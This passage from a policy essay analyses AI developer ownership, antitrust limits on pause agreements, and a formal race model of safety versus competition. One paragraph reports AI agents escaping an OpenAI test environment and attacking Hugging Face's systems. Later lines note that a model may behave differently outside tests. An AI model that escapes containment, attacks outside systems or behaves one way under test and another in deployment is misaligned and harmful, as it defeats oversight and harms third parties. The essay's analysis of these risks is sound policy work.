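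Anthropic's argument was partly right. If Google had sold its shares to a pension fund, Anthropic would have kept all the money Google had already paid for them. The damage would have come the next time Anthropic needed money. A company worth $60 billion can raise $10 billion by selling new shares that give investors 14 percent of the company. If a rushed sale of existing shares cuts its value to $45 billion, it has to give them 18 percent. Anthropic might also have lost Google's later investments, though another investor might have replaced them.

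The argument is weaker now that Anthropic has raised $107 billion from the public. But selling Google's stake quickly is less practical, because at the offer price it was worth more than all the shares sold to the public. A court or legislature that wanted Google out would have to allow several years, as Israel did for its corporate pyramids. Any ownership limit in AI is easiest to enforce when a developer is young and investors' stakes are small, but that is also when the developer most needs the money.

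### What limits would cost

Savers would lose some diversification, the protection they get from owning shares in many companies. Sean Collins, an economist at the fund industry's trade association, argued in *Proposal to Limit Institutional Investors Would Harm Millions* (2018) that a one-company rule would disrupt the retirement accounts of millions of people. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation also objects to the higher cost of diversifying in *An Analysis of Proposals to Restrict Institutional Ownership*.

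Posner and colleagues reply with research that divided the stock market into 49 industries. Holding one randomly chosen company from each provided more than 90 percent of the available reduction in risk. They estimate that their looser rule would preserve roughly 99 percent of the benefit, and savers could recover the rest by using two fund managers.

That reply is convincing for airlines, which are a small part of the stock market, but less so for AI. Sharma notes that seven technology companies make up about 35 percent of the S&P 500. Suppose Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are each 6 percent of an index, and a fund has to put all 18 percent into one of them. If that company's shares fall by 30 percent and nothing else changes, the index loses 1.8 percent and the fund loses 5.4 percent. The fund would also have to choose between whole companies because they compete in AI, which is only one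 part of their business. It cannot buy shares in Alphabet without also investing in Gemini.

Limits could also weaken supervision of managers if funds found it cheapest to comply by staying silent. Posner and colleagues expect funds that choose one company to supervise it more closely. A fund that owned 16 percent of one airline would gain on competing funds by improving it, whereas now those funds own the same airline and share the benefit. They concede that such a large shareholder might exploit the smaller ones.

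Lambert (2018) argues in *Problems with Proposed Solutions to the Common Ownership Problem* that the remedies would do more harm than good even if shared ownership softened competition somewhat, and the Cato Institute's *Calm Down about Common Ownership* takes a similar view. The evidence that index funds soften competition is too mixed to justify reorganising a whole country's pension savings. The evidence is stronger for venture investors who control a start-up's money, and legislators could write a rule for them alone.

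The 1 percent rule counts market share, and a new AI developer with no sales has none, so a fund with small stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI could still buy as much of the newcomer as it wanted. The limit would apply only once the newcomer had customers. A flat ban on backing two developers would harm newcomers much more, because most of the funds that could finance them already own part of a leading developer.

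The annual list of industries would also give officials a lot of discretion. The Supreme Court has ruled that a president can dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason, National Law Review reports, and the two remaining commissioners are both Republicans. A president could press them to add an industry to the list, or leave one off, to punish or reward its investors. That is a good reason to write the thresholds and exceptions into law, as Böhm advises.

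### Whom three of the rules would cover

| Owner | One company or 1 percent | 15 percent safe harbour | Split between infrastructure and AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified funds | Limits large funds unless they become passive; leaves most small stakes alone | Protects nearly all of them, unless they have a board seat | No effect |
| Competitors, such as Google in Anthropic | No effect, because they don't manage other people's money | Not designed for them | Covers those that also run clouds, if minority stakes count |
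| Suppliers, such as Nvidia | No effect | Not designed for them | Covers cloud companies, and chip companies if the law calls chips infrastructure |
| States | May limit large state funds | Protects small stakes without a board seat | No effect unless the state also owns infrastructure |

To see how the first rule would work in AI, suppose Anthropic and OpenAI are the two large developers in the hypothetical market with shares of 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent. Sequoia's $3 billion bought at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic, or about 0.3 percent of the industry, so Sequoia could own up to 1.7 percent of OpenAI without breaking the limit. Most of the 95 or so shared investors probably own less than that. A fund manager with 7 percent of Alphabet would own 0.7 percent of the industry through Gemini alone, and buying 2 percent of Anthropic for its index funds would take it to 1.5 percent, which is over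 the limit. The rule would therefore mainly affect index-fund managers, for whom the evidence of harm is weakest.

It would leave out Google's stake in Anthropic, which raises the clearest conflict of interest. The safe harbour would also leave it out, because Rock and Rubinfeld wrote it for financial investors and would have authorities keep judging competitors' stakes separately. A legislator who applied their limit to everyone would protect Google and Amazon, since each owns less than 15 percent of Anthropic and neither has a board seat.

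The split between infrastructure and AI systems could cover both stakes, but only if the law were drafted carefully. If it defined ownership as control, Amazon and Google could keep their Anthropic shares while giving up their own models or clouds. If it counted only shares, Amazon could keep the loans that would convert into almost a tenth of Anthropic. A simpler law could leave clouds and chips alone and cap the stake one frontier developer may hold in another, counting non-voting shares and convertible loans. A 5 percent cap would reduce the largest profit weight that Google's stake could produce from about 0.13 to 0.05, and Anthropic could still buy its computing power from Google.

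## Does stronger competition make AI less safe?

Rules that keep AI developers independent of each other would also make them compete harder. A developer afraid of losing may cut its safety tests short, so the rivals that are supposed to prevent a dominant actor could cause a disaster themselves. This is the most serious objection to regulated competition because it applies even when the rivals are honest and independent.

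### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is its skill at building AI and ranges from 0 to µ. It also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

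Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. It doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all *n* of them choose the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ *n*, and in that case the cut only adds to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

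s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is more than 1, every team takes complete precautions. With more teams, each is less likely to win and therefore to suffer from its own carelessness, but skipping precautions helps it just as much. When µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams take complete precautions, but four teams take only half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

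| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, four teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 68% | 5% | 3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 61% | 12% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking (a high µ) and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of four teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

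The bottom row is closest to the AI industry, because public tests rank new models within days. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, or let the leader win and receive *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader stays ahead only if *s*, its own safety level, is at most Δ ÷ *e*, so a leader with a small lead can't take many precautions without being overtaken. A close race keeps any developer from getting far ahead of its rivals, but it also leaves developers little time for safety.

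Regulators need to know what unreleased models can do, but they should probably not share their inspection results with the developers' competitors. In the table, when µ is 4 and there are four teams, the risk is 3 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 22 percent if every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

### What could weaken the result

In the first formula, risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by enmity. Going from two teams to four raises the risk from 0 to 50 percent, but halving enmity at the same time keeps it at 0. Competition rules can help reduce enmity, because a company loses much less by coming second if customers can switch developers and companies that fall behind can catch up.

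Customers might also reward safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safe. Suppose customers' preference for safe products offsets half of what a team loses by taking precautions. In the example with no information, four teams would then take full precautions instead of half precautions. However, customers reward only the safety they can see. They will soon abandon a coding assistant that deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether a developer skipped a test for a rare and catastrophic failure.

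In the model, any successful AI also counts as a good result, whoever controls it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, which might prevent a careless race by creating a dominant actor.

A later preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, examines when two competitors would agree to pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises it. Losing control of AI can harm a competitor more than winning would benefit it, and the competitors may not know whether the prize exists. Depending on these values and the gap between them, there are four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, the leader pauses while the one behind sprints, or both would rather pause but each fears being the only one to do so.

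The last case is the most hopeful one for regulators, as a simple example shows. Suppose pausing together is worth 3 to each company, racing while the other pauses is worth 2, racing together is worth 1, and pausing alone is worth 0. A company should pause if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to pause too, so inspections that build trust can end the race. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, each company would race whatever the other did, and inspections without penalties wouldn't help. The preprint similarly finds that agreement becomes harder as the winner's advantage grows. But it covers only two players, so it doesn't show whether four rivals are more dangerous than two.

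### What developers have done under pressure

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI then paused some training, slowed its other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra. A developer can therefore slow down without waiting for its competitors. But GPT-6 Astra was on sale by September, so the interruption was short.

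In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web.

The race model supports each side of this dispute under different assumptions. When two bitter rivals (enmity and µ both at 1) have no information about capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one team then takes complete precautions and the other changes nothing, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50 to 12.5 percent, while the chance of disaster falls only to 44 percent.

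But if the other team believes the commitment, it doesn't have to cut as many corners to win. It then does best by raising its safety to 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to 12 percent. Even the careful team is better off than before, because a disaster is no better for it than a defeat. A promise won't have this effect if the company can drop it when competition gets harder, or if the rival believes it but ignores the risk of disaster.

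On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking on its own was giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He left limits on the speed of progress to agreements among companies and governments, so that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

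Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. They also report that OpenAI delayed its stock-market listing while it continued its safety work, which is some evidence that it was willing to make a sacrifice. But in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released new leading models eight days apart. Amodei's proposal allows progress to continue, so these releases didn't break a promise, but they suggest that the companies are still racing.

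### Would shared owners slow the race?

A developer that owns part of a rival loses less when the rival wins, which lowers its enmity in the race model. Suppose two developers care only about a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and one owns 13.4 percent of the other, as Google does of Anthropic. The owner's enmity falls from 1 to 0.866. With µ at 1 and no information about capability, the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 45 percent. The other developer also becomes slightly more careful, although it owns no part of its rival.

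The same stake also reduces price competition, because profit weights work the same way in both cases. A law that capped such stakes at 5 percent would protect customers, but in this example it would raise the chance of disaster from 45 to 48 percent. These figures are illustrative, and real developers also face rivals in which they hold no stake. Google's stake in Anthropic gives it no reason to compete less hard against OpenAI or a Chinese developer.

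The example also assumes that a developer under less pressure will spend the extra time on safety. An owner who wants only higher profits might prefer that the developer save the money. If two developers each spend $10 billion a year on competing research, pausing that research for a year saves $20 billion, whether or not anyone uses the year to make AI safer.

Whether an investor in AI developers would gain from caution depends on what else it owns. Suppose a slowdown would reduce the value of AI developers by 10 percent and lower the chance of a major disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would wipe out the developers and cut the value of all other companies by 30 percent. A venture fund that owns only $2 billion in AI developers would lose $200 million from the slowdown and gain about $20 million from the lower risk. An index fund with the same $2 billion in AI developers and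 $98 billion in other companies would also lose $200 million, but it would gain about $314 million. The index fund should therefore favour the slowdown, and the venture fund should oppose it.

Founders, a trust or a nonprofit hold most of the power at Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet, so the investors with the most to gain from caution have few of the votes. The public calls for a slowdown in September came from the developers' chief executives rather than from a campaign by their shared investors. Those executives already control research budgets and release dates, so they don't need common ownership to be careful.

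Shared ownership might therefore slow a race a little, but it is an unreliable safety measure.

### What competitors may agree

An agreement to slow down raises a legal problem even if every participant is sincere. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal *per se*, which means they don't weigh its benefits. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", by comparing the benefits with the harm to competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these tests to AI:

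| Type of cooperation | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Sharing test methods, safety research or incident reports | Usually legal if companies leave out prices, release dates and other commercial plans |
| Testing each other's models | Usually legal |
| Setting open technical standards | Rule of reason |
| One developer pausing on its own | Legal, because there is no agreement |
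| Using a shared auditor whose findings make every developer pause | Uncertain; an independent auditor and fixed tests would help |
| Signing a contract to pause or delay releases | Serious risk of being illegal *per se* |
| Agreeing on a minimum price to pay for safety work | Illegal *per se* |
| Pausing because the law requires it | Legal |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. The tests covered only models that were already public, so they could not have stopped a dangerous release, but they are a good example of competitors checking each other without slowing each other down.

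Shared release conditions are harder to judge. Holland & Knight gives the example of developers agreeing not to release a model that can attack software on its own until it passes certain safety tests. Such an agreement might prevent a disaster, but it also delays a product, and the largest developers could choose tests that a newcomer can't afford. A court would treat companies more favorably if they funded safety research together but each set its own release dates.

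A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Investors who own stakes in several developers add to the difficulty, because they could profit from a joint pause even if it did nothing for safety.

### Guidance, review letters and exemptions

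American companies have had little official guidance on cooperating with competitors since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines. The agencies asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, but AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported in July that they had issued no replacement. The old guidelines protected some collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of a market, but that protection would be of little use to the leading AI developers.

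FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has since said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law can accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two leading officials from the Biden administration, also saw no need for an exemption.

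The developers don't all want the same thing. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. But by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

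The simplest remedy is new guidance. The agencies announced in 2014 that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, and Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration is considering an update for AI. The update would help developers warn each other about an attack or a model that escapes its controls, but it wouldn't necessarily protect an agreement about how fast to develop AI.

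Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't reveal its intentions. Even after a favourable letter, the department can change its mind, and states or private companies can still sue. But unlike a general exemption, the process would force developers to explain exactly what they want to restrict.

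Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable reports that lawmakers added it to the annual defence bill. Felstead would go further and amend a 1993 law that gives joint research milder treatment. Courts would then judge a safety pause under the rule of reason if it responded to a specific danger and followed a process that was open, time-limited and subject to review.

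Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, under which the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. Using the Act would be quicker than passing a new law, but it would give the president influence over which developers could proceed.

The European Union automatically exempts some joint research agreements, reasoning that companies with complementary skills can make faster progress together. The exemption doesn't cover agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. Britain has a similar exemption. Both are better suited to joint safety tests than to a coordinated slowdown.

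The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't protect AI companies from antitrust law either. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's AI company agreed to internal controls, independent audits, oversight by board committees and meetings to set safety standards, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord makes each company responsible for its own technology. Its reported terms include no antitrust exemption, and a voluntary accord couldn't override the Sherman Act anyway. The companies would still take a legal risk if they used the meetings to agree on release dates.

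### Safety rules for everyone

A law that binds every developer avoids most of these difficulties. Companies don't need to agree, and a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. In the race model with four teams, enmity at 0.5, µ at 1 and no information about capability, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the law requires at least 0.8, all four choose exactly 0.8. Each still has a one-in-four chance of winning, but the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 20 percent. Adding a fifth team wouldn't increase that risk. Such a law would reduce the risk far more than Google's stake in Anthropic does in the earlier example, and it wouldn't require competitors to own each other.

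Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, also considers regulating all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow the race. The magazine objects that expensive rules would protect companies like his from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about commercial races but doesn't want the industry to police itself. Both objections are good reasons for a public authority to write the tests and choose the auditors. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, and an evaluator may hesitate to criticise such a large customer.

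A bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted in June 2026 shows how hard it is to write safety rules that cover the right developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months. The rules would cover companies that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue threshold would spare small start-ups, but it would also miss a well-funded developer that kept its best model for itself and sold nothing.

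The draft's maximum fine is $1 million a day for each violation, while Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. Unless regulators found many violations at once, a developer might earn more by releasing a model early and paying the fine. The power to stop a release would be a stronger deterrent.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately in July as the FRONTIER Act. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Trahan published a revised outline in November, which would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce rules at least as protective. A federal minimum matters to the argument about races because, without one, a developer could gain an advantage by working under the weakest rules.

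The approach assumes that an authority can measure safety. In the model, safety is a number, *s*, that a regulator could observe directly. In practice, a system might pass every required test and still behave differently outside the test environment. If regulators require the wrong tests, all the competitors will spend their time on the same useless precautions.

It also assumes that the rules reach every developer that could win. American law can't make a Chinese developer slow down, and a treaty would need some way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear explosions because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. A data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from the outside as one that is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside could tell the difference, but both governments would have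 to let them in.
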